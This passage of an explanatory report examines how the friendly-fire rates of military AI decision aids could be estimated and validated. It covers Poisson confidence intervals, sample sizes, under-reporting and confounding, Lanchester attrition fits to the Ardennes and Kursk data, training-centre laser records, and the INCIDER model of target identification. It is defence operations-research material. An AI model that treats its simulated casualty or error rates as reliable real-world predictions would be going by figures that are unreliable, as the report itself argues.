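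*The Poisson Distribution* (Hanley, 2003) uses the classic example of deaths from horse kicks in ten army corps over twenty years. There were 122 deaths in 200 corps-years, an average of 0.61 per corps-year. The Poisson formula predicts about 109 corps-years with no deaths and 66 with one, and the records show 109 and 65.

The same model gives a range of plausible averages for any observed count. With 20 incidents, the lower limit is 12.2, the average at which 20 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 30.9, the average at which 20 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing these limits by the unit-days gives 95% intervals for the British rates that Syms calculated:

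| Campaign | Incidents | Unit-days | Incidents per unit-day | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falklands, 1982 | 20 | 242 | 0.08 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Kuwait, 1991 | 20 | 87 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.36 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 46 | 637 | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

The interval for Kuwait doesn't overlap either of the others, so chance is a poor explanation for its higher rate. But the interval is a weak test of a simulation, because models of the Kuwait campaign that predicted 0.15 and 0.35 incidents per unit-day would both fit the record.

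Simulated rates have intervals too. Ten attacks on friends in 500 shots give a range of 1.0% to 3.7%, and twenty give 2.4% to 6.2%. If the aid in the invented case made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 2% and 4% would appear about one time in ten. The army should run more simulated battles before it tries to match the simulation to the war.

When a test produces no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is λ per trial, the chance of seeing no errors in n trials is e^(−nλ). This chance falls to 5% when nλ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3/n. Squads that never fire on a friend in 500 engagements could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6%. To show that a false-hostile rate is below 0.1%, testers would have to present 3,000 friendly objects and see none labeled hostile.

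The rule works only if someone would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harms when a study records none. If soldiers report only one mistaken shot in four, 500 engagements without a report are compatible with a true rate of up to 2.4%.

### How much fighting a comparison needs

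Showing that an aid works in war takes much more data than estimating a single rate. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives an approximate formula for the exposure needed in each group, where λ1 and λ2 are the two rates:

exposure per group = 4 / (√λ1 − √λ2)²

This much exposure gives an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a Poisson count varies by about the same amount whatever the count's average is.

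Suppose an aid halves the rate from 0.1 to 0.05 incidents per unit-day. The square roots are 0.316 and 0.224, the square of their difference is about 0.0086, and the formula gives 466 unit-days. The 4 in the formula is rounded up from 3.92, so the army would need roughly 460 unit-days with the aid and another 460 without it. It would expect about 23 incidents in the group with the aid and 46 in the group without it. The total is nearly as much fighting as the three British campaigns combined, which add up to 966 unit-days. Detecting a larger change, such as a tripling from 0.1 to 0.3, would take only about 75 unit-days per group.

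If both rates are ten times lower, detecting the same proportional fall takes ten times as many engagements. Detecting a fall from 4% to 2% of engagements takes about 1,170 engagements per group, and detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 46,600. A simulation can run that many, but an army is unlikely to fight that many with good records for both groups.

These figures are also optimistic, because friendly-fire incidents tend to cluster. Goldsmith's 18 kills were spread across the 83 mock battles less evenly than the Poisson model predicts:

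| Friendly-fire kills in a battle | Battles observed | Battles predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 71 | 66.8 |
| 1 | 8 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 or more | 2 | 0.1 |

Statisticians call this extra spread overdispersion. Here the variance is about 1.7 times the mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. One reason is that a mistake can provoke more mistakes. In one battle, enemy artillery fell on a team of tanks before dawn, and another team apparently took the flashes for enemy gunfire. The two teams shot at each other and lost two tanks within about four minutes. Another reason is that conditions differ between battles, and 8 of the 18 kills happened in just 11 night attacks.

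Counting incidents instead of casualties removes some of the clustering, just as plane crashes follow a Poisson distribution more closely than deaths in plane crashes do. If a variance ratio of 1.7 remained, the army would need about 790 unit-days per group instead of 466, and the interval for Kuwait would widen to about 0.12 to 0.40.

Errors in classifying incidents further increase the required sample size. In a worked example about the spread of disease, *Power and sample size calculations for testing the ratio of reproductive values* (2023) gives a required sample of 1,273 at first, 2,540 after allowing for imperfect classification, and 4,434 after allowing for overdispersion as well. The multipliers would be different for friendly fire, but investigators who can't always tell whose shell landed face the same two problems.

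The choice of statistical model also matters. Quasi-Poisson regression, a common shortcut, scales up the variance, but it did not control false positives well in the simulations in *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017). The usual alternative is the negative binomial distribution, which has a separate parameter for the extra spread.

### Incidents that nobody recorded

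The number of recorded incidents is the true number multiplied by the fraction that people report. Dividing by that fraction corrects the count, but the fraction is a guess. Syms's team believed it knew of most of the incidents in Kuwait. If "most" means anything from 50% to 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.71 incidents per unit-day, including statistical uncertainty. These are outer limits because they combine the extremes of the reporting range and the statistical range. A longer war would reduce the statistical uncertainty, but we still wouldn't know how many incidents went unreported.

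Even in an instrumented exercise, the training centre's computer often registered that a vehicle had been hit but couldn't identify the shooter. Staff estimated that it succeeded for at most 60% of kills. At 60%, the 18 known friendly-fire kills imply that friendly fire caused about 1% of the training units' vehicle losses. If the computer identified the shooter in only 20% of kills, the share would be nearly 3%.

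Goldsmith later obtained records that observers had compiled by hand in 40 other battles. They showed that friendly fire caused 2.5% of vehicle losses, or roughly one of the about 42 vehicles lost per battle, five times as many as the computer had recorded. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the hand count covered different units and may have included weapons without instruments. Still, a fivefold gap at a site built to record who shot whom suggests that analysts should consider large corrections to wartime figures. Drug-safety researchers face similar doubts about unreported side effects, and *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten.

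Under-reporting distorts a comparison between units with and without an aid less if both report the same fraction of their mistakes. The fraction then cancels out of the ratio, although there are fewer incidents to analyse. But a unit whose aid keeps a log will probably discover mistakes that other units miss. Suppose the aid cuts the true rate from 0.10 to 0.05 incidents per unit-day and raises the reported fraction from 30% to 90%. The recorded rate rises from 0.030 to 0.045, and the aid appears to have made friendly fire more common. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that better communications could likewise make friendly fire both less likely to happen and more likely to be discovered.

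### When aided units fight different battles

Units with an aid may also face different fighting from units without it, which statisticians call confounding, and this could make a comparison of their rates badly misleading. In the training-centre data, night attacks had 8 friendly-fire kills in 11 battles (0.73 per battle), while all other battles had 10 in 72 (0.14 per battle).

Suppose an army introduces an aid that has no effect. Units without it fight 50 night attacks and 50 other battles, and at these rates they would have about 43 friendly-fire kills. Units with it fight 10 night attacks and 90 other battles, and they would have about 20. Judging by the totals, the aid would seem to have cut friendly fire by more than half. If commanders instead sent the aid to the units with the most night fighting, an effective aid could look harmful.

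The best protection is to choose at random which units get the aid first. An army that can't equip every battalion at once must choose an order anyway, and a lottery makes the units with and without the aid similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Commanders may object that the aid should go where the fighting is hardest. If it does, analysts will have to compare incidents that took place under similar conditions, such as night attacks or tank battles, and they can match only on the conditions that the records describe. Each comparison would include only a fraction of the incidents, so the army would need data from even more fighting to learn whether the aid worked.

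## Have combat simulations reproduced the casualties of past battles?

Combat simulations have matched the casualties of past battles only roughly, and mostly after analysts adjusted the simulations to fit a result they already knew. If a simulation used to test decision aids gets total losses badly wrong, its figures for how often units meet and open fire are probably wrong too, and its friendly-fire rate depends on both. Total losses are also an easier test than friendly-fire losses, because they are far more numerous and better recorded.

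### Lanchester's equations

Many combat models calculate losses with equations that the English engineer F. W. Lanchester proposed in 1914 to show why concentrating forces matters so much in modern war. He reasoned that soldiers in ancient combat fought one-on-one, so extra men couldn't all join in at once, whereas riflemen can all aim at the same target, so each additional one adds to the enemy's losses immediately.

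Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, gives the general form for two sides, Blue and Red, with strengths B and R:

Blue's losses per day = a × R^p × B^q

Red's losses per day = b × B^p × R^q

The numbers a and b measure how deadly each side's opponents are. The exponent p sets how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they depend on its own. Three combinations have names:

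| Law | p | q | A side's losses are proportional to | Typical interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 1 | 0 | The enemy's numbers | Aimed fire |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | Both sides' numbers multiplied together | Fire into a general area, where more targets mean more hits |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | Its own numbers | Disease, desertion and other losses the enemy doesn't cause |

Suppose Blue has 1,000 soldiers, Red has 500, and they are equally skilled. Under the square law with a = b = 0.1, Red's 500 soldiers cause 50 losses on the first day and Blue's 1,000 cause 100. On the second day, Red's remaining 400 cause 40 and Blue's remaining 950 cause 95. Under the linear law with a = b = 0.0002, each side loses 100 soldiers on the first day (0.0002 × 1,000 × 500) and 72 on the second.

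| Soldiers left | Blue, square law | Red, square law | Blue, linear law | Red, linear law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| After day 1 | 950 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| After day 2 | 910 | 305 | 828 | 328 |
| After day 3 | 880 | 214 | 774 | 274 |

If the fighting were continuous instead of in daily steps, the difference between the squares of the two strengths would stay constant under the square law. Blue would destroy Red and have √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, soldiers left. Under the linear law, Blue would have 500 left. An advantage in numbers is therefore worth much more under the square law.

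### The Ardennes and Kursk databases

For decades analysts could barely test these laws because few battles have daily records from both sides. The US Army's Center for Army Analysis tried to fill this gap with two databases. The first, finished in 1989, covers the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45 (the Battle of the Bulge), and the second, finished in 1996, covers the Battle of Kursk in 1943.

The Ardennes database covers 33 days and lists units' locations, activities, personnel, equipment and supplies. Lawrence, whose Dupuy Institute carries on Trevor Dupuy's work, helped compile it. He recalls that it had fields for the tons of ammunition each division, corps and army used each day, because the Army relied on its combat models to estimate how many shells it would need in a war.

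The Kursk database comes from German and Russian archives and covers the southern part of the battle from July 4 to 18, 1943. For each day, it records units' positions, whether they were fighting, and their troops, weapons, ammunition, losses and air support. On July 12, the day of the tank battle at Prokhorovka, the Soviets lost 19,422 of about 434,000 combat troops and 414 of 977 tanks. The Germans lost 2,612 of about 299,000 troops and 98 of 500 tanks. These losses include damaged tanks and soldiers who fell ill or were injured outside combat.

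Lanchester's equations use a single number for each side's strength, so analysts add up soldiers and weapons using weights they choose by judgment. A common scheme counts a soldier as 1, an armoured personnel carrier as 5, a tank as 20 and an artillery piece as 40.

### Which law fits?

Analysts have used the same Ardennes data to support all three laws. Bracken's *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign* (1995) tested a grid of values for a, b, p and q on ten of the 33 days and found that the linear law fitted best. Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. According to Dinges, Fricker's best fit was close to the logarithmic law, which would mean that a side's losses depended mainly on its own size.

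Chen and Chu (2001) then improved the fit of the linear law by adding a variable for when a side switches between defence and attack. *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (2005) used a similar variable and a tactical factor to get the square law to fit.

Dinges tested the laws on Kursk and measured the fit with a statistic called R². An R² of 1 means that the equations match every day's losses exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than the average daily loss would. A negative value means they do worse than the average. Dinges calculated it for all combat units, for units in contact with the enemy, and for units that were actually fighting. With the common weights, the results were:

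| Units included | Linear law | Square law | Logarithmic law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All combat units | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Units in contact | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Units fighting | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The laws explain almost nothing unless the analyst counts only the units that fought. On July 15 the Soviets had about 419,000 combat troops in the area, but only about 90,000 belonged to units that were fighting. A simulation of a future war has to predict which units will fight, because there are no historical records to consult.

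The fits are also easier than a real simulation because Dinges fed in each day's recorded strengths, which kept an error on one day from carrying over to the next. In a simulation that runs forward on its own, as in the Blue and Red example, errors can build up.

Even the exponents depend on the fitting method. For the fighting units, Bracken's grid search gave p = 1.7 and q = 0.5, which suggests the enemy's numbers matter most. Regression on the logarithms of the same data gave p = 0.57 and q = 1.69, which suggests the opposite.

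Dinges also let a computer choose the weights. For all combat units, this raised R² from 0.11 to 0.32, but the best weights made an artillery piece worth 615 soldiers and a tank worth only one, although the battle is famous for its tanks. The exponents rose to about 6.8, implying that doubling the enemy's strength multiplies losses by more than a hundred. For the fighting units, the best fit of all (the linear law, with an R² of 0.62) gave a tank, a gun and a soldier equal weight. With so few days of data and so many adjustable numbers, a model can easily become less believable as its fit improves.

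Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, concluded that many versions of the equations fit about equally well and that none of the three basic laws fits particularly well or is consistently best. They also found that it doesn't matter which law an analyst uses if the coefficients are right, but this applies only to describing a past battle. For a new battle, the analyst doesn't have the right coefficients, and the laws disagree about what happens when the balance of forces changes.

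### Fitting, retrodiction and prediction

All of these studies are examples of fitting, in which analysts choose a model's parameters so that its output matches a known result. In retrodiction, they set the parameters using evidence from outside a past battle, then simulate that battle. In prediction, they publish the output before the event. Fitting is weak evidence that a model will work in the next war, because a flexible enough model can match almost any result.

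*Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (Dupuy, 1990) describes how staff at NATO's military headquarters ran a model called ATLAS on the German invasion of Western Europe in May 1940. In the first run, in the early 1960s, the Allies, who had more troops and tanks, advanced to the Rhine. The analysts made adjustments and ran the model again, and the Allies reached Berlin. In reality, Germany defeated France in six weeks. The analysts decided that the historical example was worthless because weapons had changed so much. Dupuy was a harsh critic of such models and gives only his own side of the story, but he is right to object that the analysts rejected the battle as a test only after the model had failed to reproduce it.

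Dupuy's followers tested their own model more openly. In 1996 the Dupuy Institute ran its Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model on 76 battalion-sized engagements from the First World War onwards. The testers ran the model with and without a "combat effectiveness value", a multiplier for how well one side's troops fight compared with the other's.

Such a multiplier can ruin a test if analysts set it after they know the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that the defenders will cause 200 casualties, but the recorded number is 100. An analyst could decide that these defenders fought half as well as assumed, set the multiplier to 0.5 and run the model again. The model would then predict exactly 100, however bad its other assumptions were. The multiplier helps test the model only if analysts base it on other evidence, such as the same army's earlier battles.

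The Institute's test involved several later adjustments. One tester had multiplied all First World War casualties by 4 because he knew from experience that the model required it. The model then predicted far too few casualties in battles against the Japanese, so Lawrence introduced a multiplier of 2.5 for what he first called "fanaticism". He also scaled up the losses in battles shorter than four hours, so that a two-hour battle counted as a four-hour one. Lawrence acknowledged that people might call these changes "fudges".

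After the changes, the share of engagements with a good prediction was:

| Period | Attacker's losses within 5 percentage points | Defender's losses within 10 percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First World War | 70% | 70% |
| Second World War | Almost 75% | Almost 75% |
| After 1945 | 60% | About 55% |

The figure of 2.5 comes close to a retrodiction, because it came from seven battles against the Japanese but also helped to explain 15 of the 20 later battles in which the model had predicted too few casualties. Most of the armies Lawrence put in this group were communist-led, such as the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese. However, he had noticed before the test that losses differed by nationality, so he didn't choose the group blind. He planned to check the changes on a second set of battles, which would be a fairer test.

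The tolerances are also wide. If an attacker lost 2% of its troops and the model predicted 6%, the prediction would count as good. Lawrence reasons that predicting 2% instead of 1% does less harm than predicting 20% instead of 10%, which makes sense for a planner who needs to know how many replacements to send. But these tolerances are too wide for friendly fire, where the only difference between a good aid and a useless one may be 2% versus 4%.

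### How official forecasts compared with real wars

In 1987 the Pentagon asked the Logistics Management Institute, a research organisation, whether its casualty forecasts for a war in Europe were reasonable. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* (Kuhn, 1992) describes the resulting study. Researchers gathered daily casualty figures from the Second World War, including 8,297 days of combat records for individual US divisions on the Western Front, and compared them with official forecasts and simulation output.

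In the real data, casualties came in bursts separated by quieter periods and fell mainly on a few units. In Kuhn's example, a corps averages 22 casualties per 1,000 soldiers a day over the ten worst days of an attack. One of its divisions would probably lose about 109 per 1,000 in a single day, while the median for a division would be 19.

The forecasts were too high for large forces and often too low for small ones. For a US army-sized force, forecast casualties in the worst ten days were about twice what the historical data supported, and for NATO's forces as a whole they were up to four times what the data supported. For a US corps, the forecast for the worst ten days should have been more than twice as high. One simulation had sixty days of continuous peak casualties along a 600-kilometre front, as if the enemy were making its main attack everywhere at once. The defenders eventually won,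 despite a worse casualty rate than that of the German army group the Soviets destroyed in 1944.

That is a problem for testing an aid, because users would face steady fighting instead of the short, violent bursts in which they are probably most likely to make mistakes.

The 1991 Gulf War came close to testing Kuhn's own patterns as predictions, since the study had finished in January, just before the ground war. In the most successful attacks in the historical data, the attacker lost about 3 soldiers per 1,000 a day over ten days. At that rate, the US force in the Gulf would have had about 4,500 casualties, but it had only about 13% of that number. Kuhn responded by adding a new type of battle, the "disintegrated front", in which the defence collapses almost everywhere at once, and argued that the war had extended and confirmed the earlier patterns. The new category may well describe what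 happened, but the Gulf War can't count as evidence for it because Kuhn added it after the earlier patterns had overestimated the war's casualties.

Ammunition forecasts for the same war also seem to have been too high. Lawrence repeats a story he heard in a meeting that the Army's general staff doubled its models' estimate and shipped at least ten times what the troops needed. If so, the models' estimate was itself too high by a factor of about five.

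### The "base of sand"

Kuhn's findings fit a broader complaint from people who built and used these models. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) argued that the Pentagon was becoming critically dependent on combat models while paying too little attention to whether they were right. Their paper grew out of a workshop of experienced modellers from the research organisation RAND and two national laboratories. They called the Pentagon's approach "fatally flawed" and said that analysts seldom verified or evaluated the models well. They attributed the growing dependence partly to the spread of computerised decision aids in command posts.

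They blamed poor theories and standards, software problems, and a lack of contact between groups such as historians and modellers. Most of all, they blamed the absence of a vigorous science of war to supply the models with facts, and they proposed a new Pentagon office to support one.

The complaint was already old by then. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes the RAND analyst John Stockfisch, who in 1975 wanted a "major reallocating of talent" from building models to collecting evidence. The GAO, the US government's auditor, also described the scientific understanding of war as "relatively primitive".

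Davis and Blumenthal didn't think better data would make models reliable forecasters. They regarded military science as a social science, full of things nobody can measure accurately, and worried that the word "validation" implied too much certainty. They wanted analysts to use models to organise what they knew and explore what might happen. That is a reasonable use of a simulation, but it doesn't support a precise error rate such as 2%.

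### Old battles or instrumented trials?

Dupuy argued that only historical battles can validate a combat model, because they alone include "fear in a lethal environment". By his rules of thumb, a model should predict the right winner about four times out of five. Over five battles, its average casualty rate and average rate of advance should each be within a factor of about 1.5 of the historical average.

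These are modest standards. If a tester also used only five battles to check the predicted winners, guessing by coin toss would get at least four right about 19% of the time. Averaging the casualties across battles lets a large overestimate in one cancel an underestimate in another.

According to Dupuy, his opponents reply that historical records are unreliable and that past armies fought with different weapons. They prefer data from field trials, where instruments can record what happened. Dupuy's main evidence against trials comes from David Rowland, a British analyst. Defenders' rifle fire almost always stopped attacks in British exercises with simulated weapons, but attacks often succeeded in real wars. Rowland studied more than 100 small battles from the Boer War and the two world wars and found that soldiers under real fire performed seven to ten times worse than soldiers in exercises.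 Dupuy concluded that exercises were useless for validation and that historical data were generally wrong by less than a factor of two.

Neither claim holds in general. Kuhn compared 139 battalion-sized mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center with similar fighting in the Second World War and found almost no difference in overall casualty rates. Kuhn and Rowland measured different things, so both could be right. Soldiers in an exercise might shoot much better than in war but break off the fight sooner, which would leave total losses about the same. Dupuy's factor of two is clearly wrong for friendly fire, where the old figure of 2% was too low by a factor of about five or more.

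Past battles can remain a good guide to casualty rates for a long time, even as weapons change, and then suddenly stop being one. Kuhn compared battles from the 1967 and 1973 Arab–Israeli wars with similar ones from the Second World War and found almost no difference in casualty rates, despite more than twenty years of new weapons. In the Gulf War, however, casualties were far below anything in the earlier data.

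Instrumented data also have gaps. For many kills at the same training centre, the computer couldn't identify the shooter. Still, some questions require trials, because data from a 1943 battle can't show how a gunner reacts to an AI label on a screen. An army could use historical battles to check how often its simulated units fight and how many troops they lose, and use trials to measure what the aid changes. It would then have to assume that the aid has the same effect under real fire, which Rowland's results give good reason to doubt.

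### Historical loss tables in a planning aid from 2025

Current planning aids inherit these problems. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes an aid from the Swedish Defence Research Agency that recommends where to place up to 16 platoons. In the test scenario, an enemy force advances through 14 areas on a peninsula north of Stockholm. The platoons can be arranged in about 2 × 10^18 ways, so the program starts with 256 arrangements, simulates the fighting for each, and repeatedly alters and recombines the better ones.

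Each unit has a combat value, and a table gives both sides' losses based on the ratio of those values and the type of battle. The program applies the table repeatedly until one side falls to 30% of its original strength. It then scores the plan, with lower scores being better:

score = enemy strength left + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

In the test scenario, the program needed at least seven platoons to stop an enemy force of sixteen. The simulation ignores terrain and weather.

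The loss table comes from US Army teaching material, and Schubert and colleagues describe it as based on historical data. The rates of advance come from Dupuy's and Lawrence's work. Using historical inputs does not by itself validate the model, and Schubert and colleagues report no test of the aid against a real battle.

Some entries in the table look odd. In one round, an attacker loses 65% of its strength against a prepared defender twice as strong, 30% against one three times as strong, and 60% against one four times as strong. An attacker facing a prepared defence also loses 20% when it is half as strong as the defender but 40% when the two are equal. The paper doesn't explain these jumps, which could be quirks of the original data or mistakes.

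An officer reading a manual might notice such an entry and ignore it, but a program that searches thousands of plans for the best score will tend to select the plans that benefit from the table's errors. Here the program could favour sending two platoons instead of three, because the table makes the smaller force look more effective. The officer would see a recommended plan and a good score, with no sign that the plan's advantage came from one odd entry.

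The war in Ukraine involves modern weapons, so it would be a more relevant test of an AI decision aid than Kursk. But a test like Dinges's needs daily strengths and losses from both sides, and analysts didn't have those for the Ardennes and Kursk until decades after the battles.

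## Can friendly fire be simulated realistically?

Simulations can reproduce many of the ways friendly fire happens, but nobody appears to have shown that any simulation reproduces how often it happens in war. Most constructive simulations either exclude friendly fire or include it only at a rate a programmer set. Mock battles produce real mistakes, but their rate can look close to the wartime rate or many times higher, depending on what analysts count. A few researchers have instead modelled the person who decides what a target is. Those models explain the errors best, but there is little public evidence that they are accurate.

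### Why early models failed

In the early 1990s, British analysts tried to simulate friendly fire to help the Ministry of Defence decide which remedy was the best value, choosing among better information about where friendly forces were, devices that identify targets, and training. In principle, they could run the same simulated battle with each remedy and count the friendly-fire incidents. Syms calls these attempts "largely unsuccessful" and concludes that simulation didn't suit the problem, which analysts understood poorly.

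Syms doesn't describe the models, but a common way of building constructive simulations makes friendly fire hard to simulate. A widely used technical standard labels every simulated soldier or vehicle as friendly, opposing or neutral. *Sides, Force, and ROE for Asymmetric Environments* (Ceranowicz, Torpey and Hines, 2006) describes a simulation at the US Joint Forces Command in which an operator could order a unit never to shoot, to shoot only if fired on, or to shoot on sight. In each case the program read the target's true label, so no unit mistook a friend for an enemy. To save computing time, many simulations also have friendly units watch only for opposing ones, so they never treat each other as possible targets.

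The programmers had difficulty simulating insurgents who looked like civilians. At first they labelled the insurgents neutral and switched the label to "opposing" whenever one showed a weapon. Everyone with a good enough view then immediately identified that person as hostile. Later the programmers gave each simulated person separate labels for true and apparent allegiance. When they disguised a group of foreign insurgents as Iraqi police, the insurgents mistook each other for police and started shooting.

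Nobody had written this friendly fire into the program. It arose because the simulated fighters now acted on appearances. The programmers needed the insurgents to carry out attacks, so they changed the code to stop insurgents from targeting their own teams.

The usual alternative is to add mistakes using a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix. Ceranowicz and colleagues describe one that gave the chance that a sensor would misreport an activity, for example by reporting a hostile act as harmless. In a matrix for vehicles, soldiers might report 95% of friendly vehicles as friendly, 3% as neutral and 2% as hostile. The program draws a random number at each sighting to choose the report.

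Analysts can use a confusion matrix to study how mistakes affect a battle, but not to find out how often people make them. If an analyst represents a decision aid by lowering the chance of mistaking a friend for an enemy from 2% to 1%, the simulated soldiers will make half as many of these mistakes because the analyst assumed they would. The simulation also uses the same rate for a rested crew in daylight and an exhausted one at night unless someone supplies separate figures. According to Steinweg, early models used to assess the need for identification systems ignored stress and fatigue, so they predicted too little friendly fire.

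### What laser battles recorded

Live simulation avoids this problem because real people make the mistakes. At the US Army's National Training Center, where Goldsmith studied friendly fire, each vehicle's gun had a laser that sent a code for the type of weapon. Receivers on the target registered hits but ignored those from weapons that couldn't have damaged it, such as a rifle fired at a tank. A hit that counted as a kill disabled a tank's gun and set off a flashing light. The central computer then searched its records for a shot of the right type at the right moment to identify the shooter.

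Goldsmith replayed the 18 friendly-fire kills the computer recorded in 83 battles. In nine of them, the shooter fired into a friendly formation with no enemy nearby. Another six victims were fairly isolated vehicles, also with no enemy nearby. Only three victims were close to enemy vehicles, where the shooter had to tell friend from enemy. In one battle, a tank in the main defensive position fired twelve times in two minutes at a friendly tank withdrawing towards it. The range fell from 2,500 to 1,600 metres before the shooter killed the tank.

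Most of these crews had lost track of where their own side was, and Goldsmith judged that accurate information about friendly positions could have prevented 15 of the 18 kills. A simulation of an aid therefore has to let units get lost and misunderstand the plan.

Simulated artillery worked differently because lasers can't imitate a shell that falls from above. Staff typed each fire mission into the computer, which drew a box on a map where the shells would land. Controllers in the field and analysts at screens then used standard damage tables to judge whom the shells had hit. In 116 battles, units fired an average of 26.7 artillery missions per battle. A third landed on or near the enemy and 3.1% hit friendly forces. At least one artillery mission hit friendly forces in 51 of the battles. Among mortar missions, 3.6% hit friendly forces.

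### Three training centres, three ways of counting

Steinweg later collected figures from this centre and two others: the Joint Readiness Training Center, which trained infantry in wooded country and had moved to Louisiana, and a centre at Hohenfels in Germany. Each reported friendly fire in its own way:

| Training centre | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National (Goldsmith) | Friendly-fire kills as a share of vehicle losses | 1–3% |
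| National (Goldsmith) | Artillery missions that hit friends | 3.1% |
| National, 1986–90 (Steinweg) | Shots fired at friends | 11% |
| Joint Readiness, about four years (Steinweg) | Friendly-fire casualties as a share of all casualties | Just over 7% |
| Hohenfels (Steinweg) | Total incidents only | No rate |

The 11% and the 1–3% don't necessarily conflict, even though both come from the same desert. One mistake can involve many shots, as with the tank that fired twelve times, and a shot at a friend may miss. Steinweg turned the 11% into a ratio of friendly to enemy casualties by dividing the 11 shots at friends by the 89 at enemies, which gives 12.4%. That works only if a shot at a friend was as likely to kill as a shot at an enemy, and he gives no evidence that it was.

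He took the training data as support for his estimate that friendly fire causes 10 to 15% of casualties in war. Only the Joint Readiness figure uses the same measure as his historical surveys, and at 7% it is below that range and well below the 17% for American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. The gap is much larger for vehicles, with friendly fire causing 1–3% of losses at the National Training Center and 77% in the Gulf. Much of that gap is due to the Iraqis destroying so few American vehicles.

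Comparing incidents per battalion per day is fairer. Goldsmith's battles each involved one battalion-sized force, so each counts as roughly one battalion-day. Direct-fire events, including near misses, averaged 0.93 per battle, and artillery missions that hit friendly forces added 0.83. The total of about 1.8 is roughly eight times the British rate in Kuwait in 1991 and 25 times the rate in Iraq in 2003. Recorded direct-fire kills alone averaged 0.22 per battle, almost the same as the Kuwait rate of 0.23.

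Neither result shows whether the mock battles were realistic. The higher total is more comparable to the British counts, because both include near misses. But war records omit most near misses, and unit-days include days of waiting. The match with Kuwait is even less convincing, because it leaves out artillery, near misses and kills whose shooter the computer couldn't identify.

### What mock battles leave out or exaggerate

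Several features of the exercises probably made friendly fire too rare. The records left out infantry weapons, aircraft and the new Bradley fighting vehicle, which had a long-range thermal sight. Most battles involved only one battalion, so units seldom had to pass through one another's lines or fight along a shared boundary. Few battles took place at night, when friendly-fire kills were most common. The laser could also fail in smoke or dust that a thermal sight could see through, so a gunner might fire at the blurred shape of a friendly tank without the system recording a hit.

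The participants also knew that they wouldn't die, and instructors reviewed every friendly-fire incident with them in detail. Steinweg cites research in which performance began to decline after 18 to 24 hours without sleep and then fell by about 25% for each further day awake. Judgment declined before manual skill, so an exhausted crew could still load and fire quickly while losing track of who was in front of it. Other research found that people who wore chemical protective suits for long periods made up to four times as many friendly-fire errors.

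Exercises are most likely to exaggerate friendly fire from artillery. At the Joint Readiness Training Center, artillery and mortars accounted for 34% of the firing but 75% of the friendly-fire casualties. In the British catalogue of historical incidents, such weapons stopped being a major cause after Vietnam. Goldsmith points out that controllers often marked the impact some time after the mission, so an observer who saw shells landing on friendly troops was too late to stop the fire. Part of the gap may instead exist because war records often miss friendly shellfire. The exercises also understated the risk in one respect, because the simulated guns and ammunition never caused a shell to land off target.

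Comparisons of friendly-fire rates between types of battle may carry over to war better than the rates themselves. At the National Training Center, 5.6% of shots targeted friendly forces when units defended an area, compared with 25.4% in deliberate attacks. Most of the equipment's faults affected both types of battle. But real fear might affect attackers and defenders differently, and nobody has a wartime count of shots at friendly forces to check the ratio against.

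### INCIDER: a model of the person who decides

Dstl, the British defence laboratory that compiled the catalogue, tried to simulate the decision itself with a model called INCIDER (Integrative Combat Identification Entity Relationship). *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (Dean and Handley, 2006) describes a demonstration version in which one person observes one stationary object. The object may be hostile, friendly, neutral or not a target, such as an empty building.

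The simulation runs as a loop:

1. The observer starts with an expectation from the briefing, for example that anything in this area is 75% likely to be an enemy, 20% likely to be neutral and 5% likely to be a friend.
2. Eyes, sights and other sensors supply evidence, which improves as the observer gets closer. Reports of friendly and enemy positions also count, but the analyst can reduce their weight to represent old information.
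3. The program multiplies the confidence from each source by a factor that represents how far the observer trusts it. Training and skill could also affect this factor.
4. It compares the combined evidence with the expectation. An observer with a strong bias towards confirming what he already believes needs more evidence to change his mind. Personality, stress and fatigue also affect this step.
5. If the observer still isn't confident enough, he moves closer, pauses, contacts headquarters or sends a scout, depending partly on his personality. The updated belief becomes the new expectation, and the loop starts again.
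6. The loop ends when confidence reaches a threshold, or when time, distance or stress forces a decision.

The output is the probability of each identification and the time taken. INCIDER doesn't simulate the decision to fire or what happens afterwards.

A simplified calculation shows how expectation can cause an error in such a model. Suppose three observers glimpse the same friendly tank, and the blurred shape they see is twice as likely to come from an enemy tank as from a friendly one. Each will call the tank an enemy once he is 90% sure. Ignoring neutral objects, the standard rule for updating probabilities (Bayes' rule) doubles each observer's odds that the tank is an enemy:

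| Belief that it is an enemy before looking | Belief after one glimpse | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 67% | Looks again |
| 75% | 86% | Looks again |
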